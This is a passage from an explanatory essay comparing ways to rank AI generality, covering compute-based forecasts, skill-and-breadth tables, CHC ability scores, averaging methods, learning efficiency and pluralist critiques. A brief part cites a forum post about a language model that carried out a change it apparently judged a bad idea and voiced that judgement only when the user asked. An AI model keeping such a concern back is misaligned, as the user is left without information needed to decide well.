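Researchers had also found better methods. If a new method reaches the same result with a tenth of the computation, Aschenbrenner counts it as a tenfold increase in "effective compute". He put these gains at one to two orders of magnitude between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Together with the larger computers, he estimated, they increased effective compute by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude in four years.

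He then looked ahead to the end of 2027. He thought companies would very likely spend enough to add two orders of magnitude of computing, and that three were plausible. Better methods might add the equivalent of one to three more, with two as his best guess. From the combined range of three to six, he settled on about five, a 100,000-fold increase. That roughly matched the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so he expected a similar improvement. If GPT-2 was like a preschooler and GPT-4 like a smart high-schooler, another jump of that size should lead to something that outperforms people with PhDs.

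His best guess of five orders of magnitude in four years is a little high by his own figures. He gives the long-run trends as half an order of magnitude a year each for computing and methods, which adds up to four. To reach five, companies would have to spend more than the trend implies. But this difference matters less than his inference from computing to school stages.

That step works only if the stages are evenly spaced on the logarithm of effective compute. Written as a formula, the assumption is:

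level = a + k × log₁₀(effective compute)

Here a and k are constants, and k is the amount of ability that each tenfold increase adds. If GPT-2 and GPT-4 are five orders of magnitude apart, the distance from preschooler to high-schooler is 5k, and another five orders of magnitude add another 5k. AI would reach the expert level by 2027 only if the distance from high-schooler to expert is also 5k or less. If it were 10k, progress at the same rate would take eight years instead of four, and AI would reach that level in 2031.

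Whether the models grew at a steady rate depends on the ages chosen for the three grades. By Aschenbrenner's account, GPT-3 was little more than a larger GPT-2, so that step took about 1.9 orders of magnitude. The step to GPT-4 took between 2.4 and 4.1, including the gains he attributes to better methods. If the preschooler is four, the elementary schooler eight and the high-schooler sixteen, the models gained about two years of age per order of magnitude in the first step and between two and three in the second, so growth was steady or speeding up. But the elementary schooler could just as well be ten, in which case the models gained about three years per order of magnitude in the first step and between one and a half and two and a half in the second, so growth was slowing down.

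Ages are no better as a unit of ability, because the same number of years can bring very different changes. Aschenbrenner remarks that AI was developing at roughly three times the pace of a child, which fits twelve years of childhood in four years of research. Another twelve years would make the high-schooler 28, about when many people finish a doctorate. But a 28-year-old researcher differs from a smart 16-year-old mostly in training and experience in one subject, while a four-year-old and a 16-year-old differ in nearly everything they can do.

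Aschenbrenner's better evidence comes from tests. On MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems, the best models' scores rose from about 5% in 2021 to 50% in the middle of 2022, and later to over 90%. Forecasters had expected much slower progress. He argues that performance on many tasks rises steadily with computing power, and adds in a footnote that "it's usually just a matter of finding the right log-log graph" (one with logarithmic scales on both axes). Such graphs can help predict a particular score, but they don't provide a unit for measuring intelligence.

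The same test shows that the grades fit only loosely. On MATH, whose problems are meant for high-schoolers, GPT-4 scored about 53% in early 2023. A computer science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics scored about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%.

Aschenbrenner admits that the comparison with children is "highly imperfect" and that his margins of error are large. Companies might run out of training text before they find a substitute. He also expects growth in computing to slow sharply in the 2030s, because nobody can keep multiplying their spending. If the next stage is further away than the last one, much of the progress towards it might have to happen at that slower rate. His deadline, the end of 2027, has not yet passed.

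### Unevenness and hobbling

In *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024), Trent Kannegieter called the forecast's starting claim, that GPT-4 is as smart as a bright high-schooler, the first "leap of faith" in its argument. High-schoolers can drive and multiply long numbers accurately, and the AI models of the time could not. The models could write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, which a typical high-schooler can't, but they also made mistakes a high-schooler wouldn't, such as recommending glue to thicken pizza sauce. Kannegieter argued that if GPT-4 were at a high-schooler's level, it would already be doing far more of the jobs that high-schoolers do.

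Some of these examples are weaker than others. GPT-4 had no body, so its inability to drive is poor evidence of low intelligence, and lists of failures go out of date as companies release new models. Kannegieter's more lasting point is that models and people have different strengths, so plotting their growth on one axis hides the tasks a model does poorly. An employer who reads a high-school applicant's good essay can infer that the applicant probably won't invent a source. Several lawyers mistakenly inferred the same about GPT-4.

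Aschenbrenner knew that GPT-4 was uneven, and he explained this by saying the model was "hobbled". He argued that it already had most of the raw intelligence, but that the way people used it kept this intelligence from showing. For example, early users made language models answer hard mathematics problems immediately, without working through them. When researchers let the models write out their steps, they did much better, although the models had learned nothing new.

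He also cited tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which gave versions of GPT-4 tasks that require a series of actions. The basic model completed 5% of them, and the version OpenAI released, after further training, completed 20%. With still more training, better tools and software to organise its work, the figure rose to nearly 40%. On real software problems, GPT-4 alone solved about 2%, while Devin, a coding system, raised this to between 14% and 23%. Both results suggest that a first test can badly underestimate what a model can do.

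These results do not show that all the remaining weaknesses had the same cause. Kannegieter, for instance, doubted that internet access would help a model that could not tell good information from bad. And if supporters can blame any failure on hobbling, they can keep calling the model a high-schooler whatever it gets wrong. Aschenbrenner partly guarded against this by naming the faults he meant, including the lack of long-term memory and the inability to use a computer or work on anything for more than a few minutes. If companies fixed those and the model still failed at things high-schoolers find easy, he would have been wrong about the cause.

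In the meantime, the label describes a model that nobody had. Critics also asked why GPT-4 was not already doing research, if it was as able as a smart high-schooler and an AI researcher's job was as "fairly straightforward" as Aschenbrenner believed. A company could run thousands of copies at once. He would presumably answer that none of them could yet work on a problem for long. But working on a problem for weeks is a large part of what separates a researcher from a clever student, so it is odd to leave that ability out of the intelligence that the stages are meant to measure.

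Another objection is that AI models don't learn the way children do. A preschooler constantly picks up new games, tools and social rules, and partly decides what to learn next. This is how a preschooler can grow into an AI researcher. GPT-2 could not find itself better training material or arrange to practise what it was bad at. It did not turn into GPT-4, which was a new network that OpenAI built and trained. In Turing's terms, the engineers made a new child machine each time and gave it a longer education.

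Aschenbrenner could fairly reply that he was comparing what models and children can do at one moment, and that models had begun to learn in a limited way. When researchers gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro a dictionary and a grammar of Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, it learned to translate from English about as well as a person using the same materials. He concedes that nobody had a good way to make such learning permanent. But the automated researchers he envisions for 2027 would have to learn from their own experiments. He leaves this ability out when he grades GPT-2, yet it is essential at the top of his scale, so models cannot get there just by having more of what GPT-2 had.

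### Bringing up a model

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, treats the ability to learn as central. In November 2025 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast why he thinks people generalise better than models do, and how he expects Safe Superintelligence's system to keep learning once people are using it. He compared the system he hopes to build to a superintelligent 15-year-old. In *Ilya Declares the End of the Scaling Era*, Ojha takes this to mean a system that starts with an enormous capacity for growth rather than complete knowledge.

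Sutskever uses a 15-year-old to describe somebody who knows little so far but can learn almost any job, much as Turing hoped for a machine with many blank pages. He does not mean a mental age of 15, since a system that scored like an average 15-year-old would hardly be superintelligent. By his standard, a model could score above most PhDs on a science test and still lack the ability to learn that he is looking for.

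Amanda Askell, a philosopher who works on the character of Anthropic's model Claude, is more concerned with what the adults should do. She has compared her position to that of a parent who discovers that their six-year-old is a genius and will see through any bluff. In January 2026, Anthropic published a long document that sets out the values it wants Claude to have and explains the reasons for them. Askell hopes that a model given reasons will behave better in unforeseen situations than one given only a list of rules.

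She took the comparison further on the podcast Offline with Jon Favreau while discussing models that become much smarter than people. You try to teach a child to be good and explain your values, she said, "and then you're like, what do they do when they're like 15?" The worry assumes only that a model may one day be more capable than the people teaching it, who should therefore teach it early. It does not assume that the stages are evenly spaced or that today's Claude resembles a six-year-old.

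Murati drew a more reassuring conclusion from the growth in ability. Golec (2024), in *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future*, reports that she told her Dartmouth audience that "it's much easier to direct a smarter system", because one can tell it what not to do. A 15-year-old understands instructions better than a toddler does, but may still not follow them.

Parents also have help that AI developers may lack. Human children are born with dispositions that make upbringing possible, such as attachment to their caregivers, and parents can guess what a child feels by remembering their own childhood. Turing warned that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". He expected this to apply most strongly late in the machine's education, which is when Askell's question about the 15-year-old would arise.

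## The view that generality comes in degrees along several axes

Some researchers accept that one system can be more general than another, but measure generality along more than one axis. They may record breadth separately from skill, score ten abilities one by one, or measure how efficiently a system learns. A single rating, such as a school stage, can't distinguish a system that does a few things brilliantly from one that does many things passably.

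### Skill and breadth

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, classify AI systems by performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. The group, at Google DeepMind, filled in the table with examples from 2023 and earlier:

| Performance | Narrow | General |
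|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1. Emerging: equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | none yet |
| 3. Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none yet |
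| 4. Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5. Superhuman: better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | none yet |

The percentiles compare a system with adults who have the skill. For example, Morris and colleagues would compare a system's English prose only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English, which is a harder standard than comparing it with everyone's.

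Morris and colleagues rate a general system by the highest level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, they judged the leading language models Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, so they called the models "Emerging AGI". They also wanted developers to publish each model's full mix of levels, so that users and policymakers would know how uneven its performance was likely to be. The order in which a model acquires skills can also matter for safety. For example, strong chemical engineering skills may be dangerous in a model that has not yet acquired strong ethical reasoning.

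When systems are rated on two axes, performance and generality, some pairs can't be ranked. Stockfish, a modern chess program, ranks above Deep Blue because it performs better and is no narrower. But Deep Blue rates higher than ChatGPT on performance and lower on generality, so neither ranks above the other. Legg, who co-authored the two-axis proposal, also developed a formula with Hutter that would have given each a number and ranked one above the other.

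General systems are still ranked by level, and a system's level depends on what "most tasks" means. Morris and colleagues don't set a threshold, but they expect it to be very high and below 100%, since no person performs consistently across all tasks either. Suppose a model matches the median skilled adult on 85 tasks out of 100. It is a Competent AGI if the threshold is 80 and still an Emerging one if the threshold is 90. Its level also depends on how the list divides tasks, because splitting an ability into several tasks gives it more weight. A model that miscounts objects loses one point if counting is a single task and three if counting eggs, cars and people are separate tasks.

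DeepMind's table has six levels of skill but only two of breadth. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) instead proposes five levels of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), these levels depend on how many tasks an agent has mastered and how varied the tasks are. This would separate AlphaZero, which plays chess, Go and shogi, from Deep Blue, although DeepMind's table classes both as narrow.

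### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI chose a single line. In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that the company had shown its employees five stages on the way to AGI:

1. Chatbots can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners can solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools to hand.
3. Agents can spend several days acting on a user's behalf.
4. Innovators can help to invent things.
5. Organizations can do the work of a whole organization.

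OpenAI thought it was at the first stage and close to the second. The list may describe the order in which one company's chatbots improve, but other systems need not follow that order. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, helps scientists make discoveries but cannot hold a conversation.

The stages also combine ability with independence. A company could let a mediocre model act unsupervised for days, and the model would resemble an agent without first becoming a good reasoner. Morris and colleagues separate the two by giving autonomy its own six levels, from no AI to an AI that acts entirely by itself. In their account, greater ability makes more autonomy possible, but developers decide how much to allow.

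### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at them. It takes its axes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model of human abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) recounts that Kevin McGrew, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, had earlier listed sixteen broad abilities in that tradition, including smell, touch and movement. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities because they want to measure the mind, not its sensors or limbs. They score ten mental abilities, each worth 10%, and count a total of 100% as AGI.

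Each ability's score is the sum of the points for its parts. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for understanding what other people know, 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation, which means working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback. One question about what other people know asks whether a shopper who picks up a can of Pringles is likely to know that the chips inside are mouldy. GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10, with full marks for deduction, planning and understanding what other people know, half marks for induction and none for adaptation. GPT-4 scored 0.

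| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

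Two thirds of GPT-4's points come from the first three rows, where a model can learn most of what it needs from text. GPT-5 improved most in reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Neither model could store new memories. The tests check for this by, for instance, asking the model to recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that one ability can hide such gaps by substituting for another. A programmer can paste a whole codebase into the prompt so that the model doesn't have to remember it, but this takes a lot of computation and fails when the material builds up over weeks. A model that searches the web can also seem to have a more reliable memory than it does.

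The definition specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so people grade the models by hand. A developer therefore cannot raise the score just by training on known questions, but two graders may disagree. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores for only these two models, so the table describes systems well behind Astra.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are a choice. A system with full marks for everything gets 100% under any weights, but below that the weights make a large difference. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also borrows abilities from the CHC model but gives half the total to sensing and movement. A chatbot without a body could then score at most 50%, however well it reasoned.

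The weights therefore matter if the total is treated as a distance to AGI. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) wrote in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that the score puts AI "already halfway to AGI" and that the rest would mostly take ordinary research and engineering. Khoja co-authored the definition, but here he was giving his own opinion. The remaining 43 points may be much harder to gain than the first 57, and 10 of them are for memory storage, where two years of progress had added nothing. In their newsletter, Khoja also forecast a 50% chance of a score of at least 95% by the end of 2028. A system could reach 95% with only 5 of the 10 points for memory storage.

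### What an average hides

Suppose one system scores 100 on five abilities and 10 on the other five, while another scores 55 on all ten. The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, is 55 for both:

(5 × 100 + 5 × 10) ÷ 10 = 55

The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. For the uneven system it is the square root of 100 × 10, or about 32. The even system still gets 55. A geometric mean penalises unevenness because a low score reduces the whole product, and a single zero makes the mean zero.

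Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the arithmetic mean lets a system make up for a missing ability with an unrelated strength. He proposes averaging the scores from a range of means, from the arithmetic mean to means stricter than the geometric mean. By that measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%.

The stricter means handle zero scores badly. Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, using an early version of its profile that added up to 58%. But GPT-5 scored 0 for memory storage, so its true geometric mean is 0. Fourati gets 16% by replacing the zero with a millionth of full marks. Replacing it with a hundredth would have given about 39%.

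A small improvement in one ability can also raise the geometric mean sharply. If GPT-5's score for memory storage rose from 0 to 30%, its arithmetic mean would go from 57% to 60%, and its geometric mean from 0 to 54%. Fourati finds a similar jump in his own measure and takes it as a sign of how much the weakest ability holds a system back. But how much a weakness matters depends on the job. Neither mean can be right for both an assistant on a month-long project, which needs to remember last week, and a translator, which loses nothing by having no sense of rhythm.

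Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score can mislead. A system with 90% overall and nothing for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total. But each of those scores is also a sum. GPT-5's 6 points for hearing all come from transcribing speech and from the quality of its own voice. It got no points for telling similar speech sounds apart, keeping a beat or judging music.

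### Profiles without a total

Google DeepMind returned to the subject in March 2026 with a paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, including Morris and Legg. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) divides general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and holding back an impulse). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight.

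Burnell and colleagues propose testing a system in three steps:

1. Give it many tasks for each faculty, preferably private ones that it cannot have seen in training, and have an outside party check the results.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.
3. Work out what percentage of those people the system beats on each faculty, and plot the ten results side by side.

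This approach replaces the single "general" column of 2023 with ten axes, and compares systems with a broader sample of the population instead of skilled adults. It gives no total score, so it doesn't need weights for the different faculties, though the tasks within each faculty still have to be combined. It no longer treats speed as a separate ability, because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of their score.

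Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the human median on all ten faculties would match at least half of the people in the sample. This understates the achievement, because few people are above the median on all ten, and a typical adult would fail the test. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would pass. If scores followed bell curves and every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, one in eleven would pass.

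There are no results so far, and the profiles in the paper are of three imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues say that existing tests cover attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition poorly. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, the blog post that announced the framework, Burnell and Kelly (2026) invited outsiders to build the missing tests in a competition.

The results will also depend on what counts as the system. Burnell and colleagues want to test a model together with its tools and the software around it, because people use it that way. They compare this to deciding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Such software can have a large effect, as Astra's two very different scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games show.

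### Skill and the efficiency of learning

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google and later a co-founder of ARC Prize, thought that tests of skill measured the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew beforehand and how much experience it needed. Leaving out some details, such as how much each task matters, his formula is:

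intelligence = average over tasks of [difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)]

Prior knowledge is the useful information the system had before it started to learn the task, and experience is the information it received while learning. Generalising is difficult when the test situations differ a lot from those the system practised on.

Suppose two programs become equally good at a new board game, so a test of skill would rate them equal. The game has a difficulty of 10, and both programs start with 2 units of prior knowledge, but one needs 3 units of experience and the other needs 98. Dividing difficulty by the sum of prior knowledge and experience gives the first program a score of 10 ÷ (2 + 3) = 2 and the second a score of 10 ÷ (2 + 98) = 0.1.

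Chollet separated skill from intelligence because developers can make a system more skilled without making it more intelligent. As Krakauer summarises the argument, enough training data can produce a skill without any general capacity to reason. Engineers can also program the knowledge in directly, as Deep Blue's did. If a language model and a student write equally good essays, but the model has read far more, Chollet's definition suggests that the student is more intelligent. The comparison is rough, because the student also started with whatever evolution supplies and had years of seeing and hearing.

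Nobody can calculate the formula exactly because, like Legg and Hutter's, it relies on the lengths of shortest programs. It is also hard to tell how much of a model's training text bears on a given task. Chollet's practical solution was the first ARC-AGI test, a set of puzzles that require little beyond basic ideas of objects, numbers and shapes. Since everybody starts with roughly the same relevant knowledge, differences in scores should better reflect differences in the ability to learn.

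An employer may not care how a model acquired its skills, as long as it does the work. But how efficiently the model learns matters when the work changes and there are few examples to learn from. Morris et al. and Burnell et al. both include learning among the abilities a general system needs, so a system could score high on their scales for existing skills and low for learning.

### Whether human axes fit machines

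The CHC model separates working memory from reasoning because people's scores on the two are related but differ enough for psychologists to tell them apart. A machine's abilities might divide differently. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that psychological tests might not measure the same thing in a computer as in a person, and that researchers would have to check this before using them.

In one of the working memory tasks that Hendrycks and colleagues use, the test-taker gets the list "Fleep, Zorp, Glim, Chair" and has to give the nonsense words in alphabetical order. A person who hears the words once has to hold them in mind while sorting them, but a language model still has them in its prompt. People who do well on such tests also tend to reason well, but GPT-4 got full marks for working memory with text and none for reasoning. Its working memory score may be accurate, but it doesn't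 support the conclusions that a psychologist would draw from a person's score.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, so human abilities are the natural place to begin. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that borrowing the list from psychology has another advantage, because people who want to claim AGI cannot revise it to suit themselves. They can still choose how to adapt the tests to machines and how to combine the scores.

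Burnell and colleagues concede that some human faculties will probably prove irrelevant to machines, and they are certain that machines will develop abilities outside their list. Some machines can already do things that aren't on it, such as sensing distances with lasers. They added one machine ability to the list, taking in text directly, because language models do this without seeing or hearing the text. They also reply that the faculties on their list describe what a system can do, regardless of how it does it.

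These replies are good enough for deciding whether a machine can match people, because that comparison is about human abilities, however the machine works inside. They are weaker for using a profile to explain a model's mistakes or predict its performance at a new job. Burnell and colleagues say researchers still have to establish how each faculty relates to practical work.

Lists of abilities may also miss how a system tends to behave. *a bad definition of agi*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a language model that made a change its user had requested and said the change was a bad idea only when the user asked. The post compares it to a hairdresser who gives you the haircut you asked for and then says you look awful. A test of judgement might not detect this problem, because the model judged the change correctly once asked. Burnell and colleagues would call this kind of tendency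 a propensity, and they leave propensities for separate tests.

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", is a way to check whether a set of axes works for machines. Lexin Zhou and colleagues introduced it in 2025 in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They first had a language model rate some 16,000 questions from twenty benchmarks, using written criteria for eighteen scales that run from 0 to 5 or more. The scales cover things like attention, logical reasoning, several kinds of knowledge, and how unusual the task is. A chemistry question might need level 4 knowledge but only level 2 reasoning.

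Zhou and colleagues then measured how often each AI model succeeded as the demand on one scale rose. They defined the model's ability on that scale as the level at which it succeeded about half the time. A model with level 5 knowledge and level 2 reasoning would probably answer the chemistry question but fail a logic puzzle that needs level 4 reasoning. Its average score on a benchmark that mixed the two kinds of question would not show why it passed some and failed others.

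Because the tasks and the models are rated on the same scales, the ratings can be used to predict results on new questions. For GPT-4o and one of Meta's Llama models, the predictions were right about 88% of the time. That figure alone is weak evidence, since always predicting success would be right 80% of the time for a model that answers 80% of questions correctly. However, the ratings also outperformed predictors trained directly on the text of the questions, especially on unfamiliar benchmarks. The scales therefore measure something real about these models, but because people designed them, an ability that nobody has thought of would have no scale.

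## The view that there is no single ladder

Profiles like those of Hendrycks and colleagues are based on the assumption that a short list of abilities can describe any system. Pluralists about intelligence doubt that one list could cover every kind of mind, and deny that there is a correct way to rank minds using such a list. Some even deny that general intelligence exists, in people or in machines. Psychologists had similar arguments about children and animals long before language models existed.

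### Gardner's intelligences and the ranking of animals

In *Frames of Mind* (1983), the Harvard psychologist Howard Gardner argued that people have seven separate intelligences. Five are linguistic, logical-mathematical, musical, spatial and bodily, and the other two are for understanding other people and understanding oneself. He later added an eighth, for recognising kinds of plants and animals. Some of his evidence came from brain injuries, such as strokes that take away someone's speech but leave their musical ability intact, which suggests that the two depend on different parts of the brain. He also pointed to prodigies and savants, who are outstanding in one area and ordinary or weak in others.

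Most psychologists who study test scores reject the theory, because abilities that Gardner called separate tend to correlate. In 2006 Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon gave 200 adults two tests for each of the eight intelligences. The tests that mainly required reasoning were strongly related to the general factor, whichever intelligence they belonged to. Tests that relied more on the senses, movement or personality were less strongly related to it. Gardner replied that written tests of this kind mostly measure language and logic. His reply would be more convincing if the eight intelligences had come out independent on other tests taken by many people. The brain injuries are weaker evidence for his theory than they seem, because an injury can damage one ability and spare another even if the two are correlated across people, just as a broken leg doesn't weaken the arms, although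 people with strong legs tend to have strong arms.

William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell criticized the ranking of animals in 1969. Researchers at the time tested fish, rats, cats and monkeys and presented the results as steps in the evolution of human intelligence. Hodos and Campbell objected that evolution is a branching tree. Monkeys did not descend from cats, nor cats from rats, and each lineage has evolved separately since it split from the others. Hodos and Campbell traced this ranking to the *scala naturae*, the ancient idea that all beings form a ladder from lowest to highest.

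This shows that living animals are not stages on the way to humans, but it does not rule out ranking them by how well they solve problems. Cousins can differ in height although neither is the other's ancestor. In 2006, Robert Deaner and colleagues pooled studies of primates and found that some groups, particularly the great apes, did better than others across many kinds of task. The objection therefore applies to Yudkowsky's line from the mouse to Einstein if the line is meant as a path that AI has to follow, but not if it is only a rough ordering by ability.

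### Three complaints about "human-level"

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has made a similar criticism of AI research. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, summarises a talk in which she listed common fallacies about progress in AI. One is to assume that a chess computer's intelligence is continuous with a person's. Another is to think of intelligence as something "pure" that can be described without mentioning the goals, biases and limits of whoever has it. Human learning, for example, depends on curiosity and on watching where other people look.

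In February 2026, Chilson and Schwitzgebel made a more systematic case. They reject the usual sequence in which AI progresses from narrow systems to human-level AGI and then to superintelligence. They have three objections to the middle step, human-level AGI.

First, the standard for human-level intelligence keeps shifting. Many people regarded chess as a pinnacle of human thought until machines mastered it, and then decided that it had not required much intelligence. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, said in 2026 that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. He now thinks they still cannot learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. Changing the standard can be reasonable, as it was when people stopped treating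 chess as a sign of broad ability after Deep Blue. But predictions of human-level AI from different decades may then be about different things.

The human level is also vague because it has the same weighting problem as Legg and Hutter's formula. Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider a formula that gives a low total to any system that fails badly at something important, however well it does elsewhere. Someone would still have to decide what is important and what counts as failing badly.

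Chilson and Schwitzgebel's third complaint is that nothing makes humans the natural standard. Apes are bad at spelling but presumably have some general intelligence, so machines could be measured against apes instead. People learn to speak easily but find abstract logic hard, read slowly, and forget much of what they learn. They can carry out their plans only in a small part of the universe, and not in the deep sea or the centre of a star. Judging a language model by how it performs in a desert without electricity is, the two argue, like a dolphin judging people by how well they echolocate.

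Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues used the same complaint in *Nature* in 2026 to defend the claim that AI has already reached the human level. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they say that requiring a body for intelligence shows an "anthropocentric bias", since people would call an alien intelligent if it spoke to them only by radio. The post rejects this accusation as unfair. People who object to human-centred standards can still disagree about whether a particular machine is intelligent.

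The third complaint matters most for a scale meant to cover every possible mind. It matters less for an employer who wants to know whether a machine can replace an accountant, because that employer has good reason to compare the machine with accountants.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel could drop the first two complaints if a single real capacity lay behind performance in many areas, because researchers could then measure it directly. They doubt that such a capacity exists. Picking out a cup on a cluttered table, grasping it with five fingers and noticing that its owner is annoyed all require very complex processing. They see no reason to think these abilities come from the same capacity as solving verbal puzzles. But a definition of intelligence without them would exclude much of what people use their brains for and much of what AI researchers have tried to build.

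Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The more kinds of goals and environments it covers, the more general it is. Any system that can achieve anything is at least a little general, but no finite system is completely general. This definition is close to Legg and Hutter's, but without the weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that even the list of goals and environments would be arbitrary.

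### Strange intelligence and savant systems

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call typical human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to be "strange". Schwitzgebel had earlier described Chilson's idea in a blog post, *Strange Intelligence, Strange Philosophy* (2023). Familiarity is similarity to us, so it comes in degrees. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, but both animals need to find food and a mate, and a language model doesn't. A model's intelligence can also be familiar in one way and strange in another. A model that passes Turing's imitation game talks like a person but may produce its answers very differently.

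In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) had already proposed the category of savant systems, which combine large strengths with large weaknesses. A chatbot can write ten pages in seconds and draw on more text than anyone could read. It may also make up a source or agree with whatever the user believes, more than adults usually do. People have limits too, such as a working memory that holds only about three to seven items.

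Schneider distinguishes general intelligence from what she calls strict AGI. Dogs and octopuses are generally intelligent in her sense because they combine different kinds of information and respond flexibly to new situations, and she thinks chatbots now qualify too. Strict AGI would match the behaviour of a normal human on cognitive tasks. To build it from a chatbot, engineers would have to fix the chatbot's weaknesses, but also slow it down and make it forget most of what it had read. They have little reason to do that just to meet a definition. A system could therefore surpass people at everything without ever resembling a human, and anyone waiting for a humanlike machine as a warning might not notice when this happens.

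The argument works even for someone who believes in a single scale. A machine that rises from below the human level to above it must pass the human total at some point, but it can do so with a different mixture of scores. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this to hikers who take different paths up a mountain but all pass three quarters of its height, though they don't believe intelligence has a well-defined summit. They also have reservations about the word "savant", because of the common stereotype that autistic people are savants, when most are not.

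The idea of strange intelligence implies that a surprising mistake need not show a lack of intelligence. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that no person sees a difference, yet an image classifier will put it in the wrong category. In a 2019 paper that Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the altered pictures contained real patterns, invisible to people, to which classifiers responded consistently. This finding counts against some critics' conclusion that such programs don't understand the categories at all. People also make ridiculous mistakes, such as seeing two equal lines as unequal in an optical illusion, and nobody takes this to show that humans lack general intelligence.

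Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a single result, whether a bizarre failure or an excellent performance, does not show whether a system has general intelligence. They apply this to high scores on IQ tests, where language models can already score above the human average. In people, a high score goes with a wider set of abilities, but researchers established that link only in humans, so it may not hold for machines.

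They give a similar warning about ethics, which is that intelligence may not be a sign that a being can feel. The two seem to go together in animals, but they might not in a strange intelligence, so a very capable machine could lack feelings altogether.

### LeCun and Hassabis on the word "general"

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence was "complete BS". He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only looks general to humans. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that his main example was chess. He said "we suck at it" because a player has to follow many branching sequences of moves and replies, and people don't have enough memory to follow more than a few.

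Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but claimed that the human brain has a general architecture, which could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He likened it to a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation. He was also unimpressed by the chess example, and was struck instead that a brain that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, along with science and the Boeing 747.

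LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary. He accepted that a trained person with unlimited pens and paper could carry out any computation, but said that the brain would be horribly inefficient at the vast majority of them. He supported this with a calculation about vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. Suppose that each is either on or off, and that a visual task is a rule that answers yes or no to every possible pattern of signals. With only three fibres there would be 2³ = 8 patterns, and 2⁸ = 256 different rules. With a million fibres, the numbers are:

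possible rules: 2^(2^1,000,000)

rules a brain could follow: at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵)

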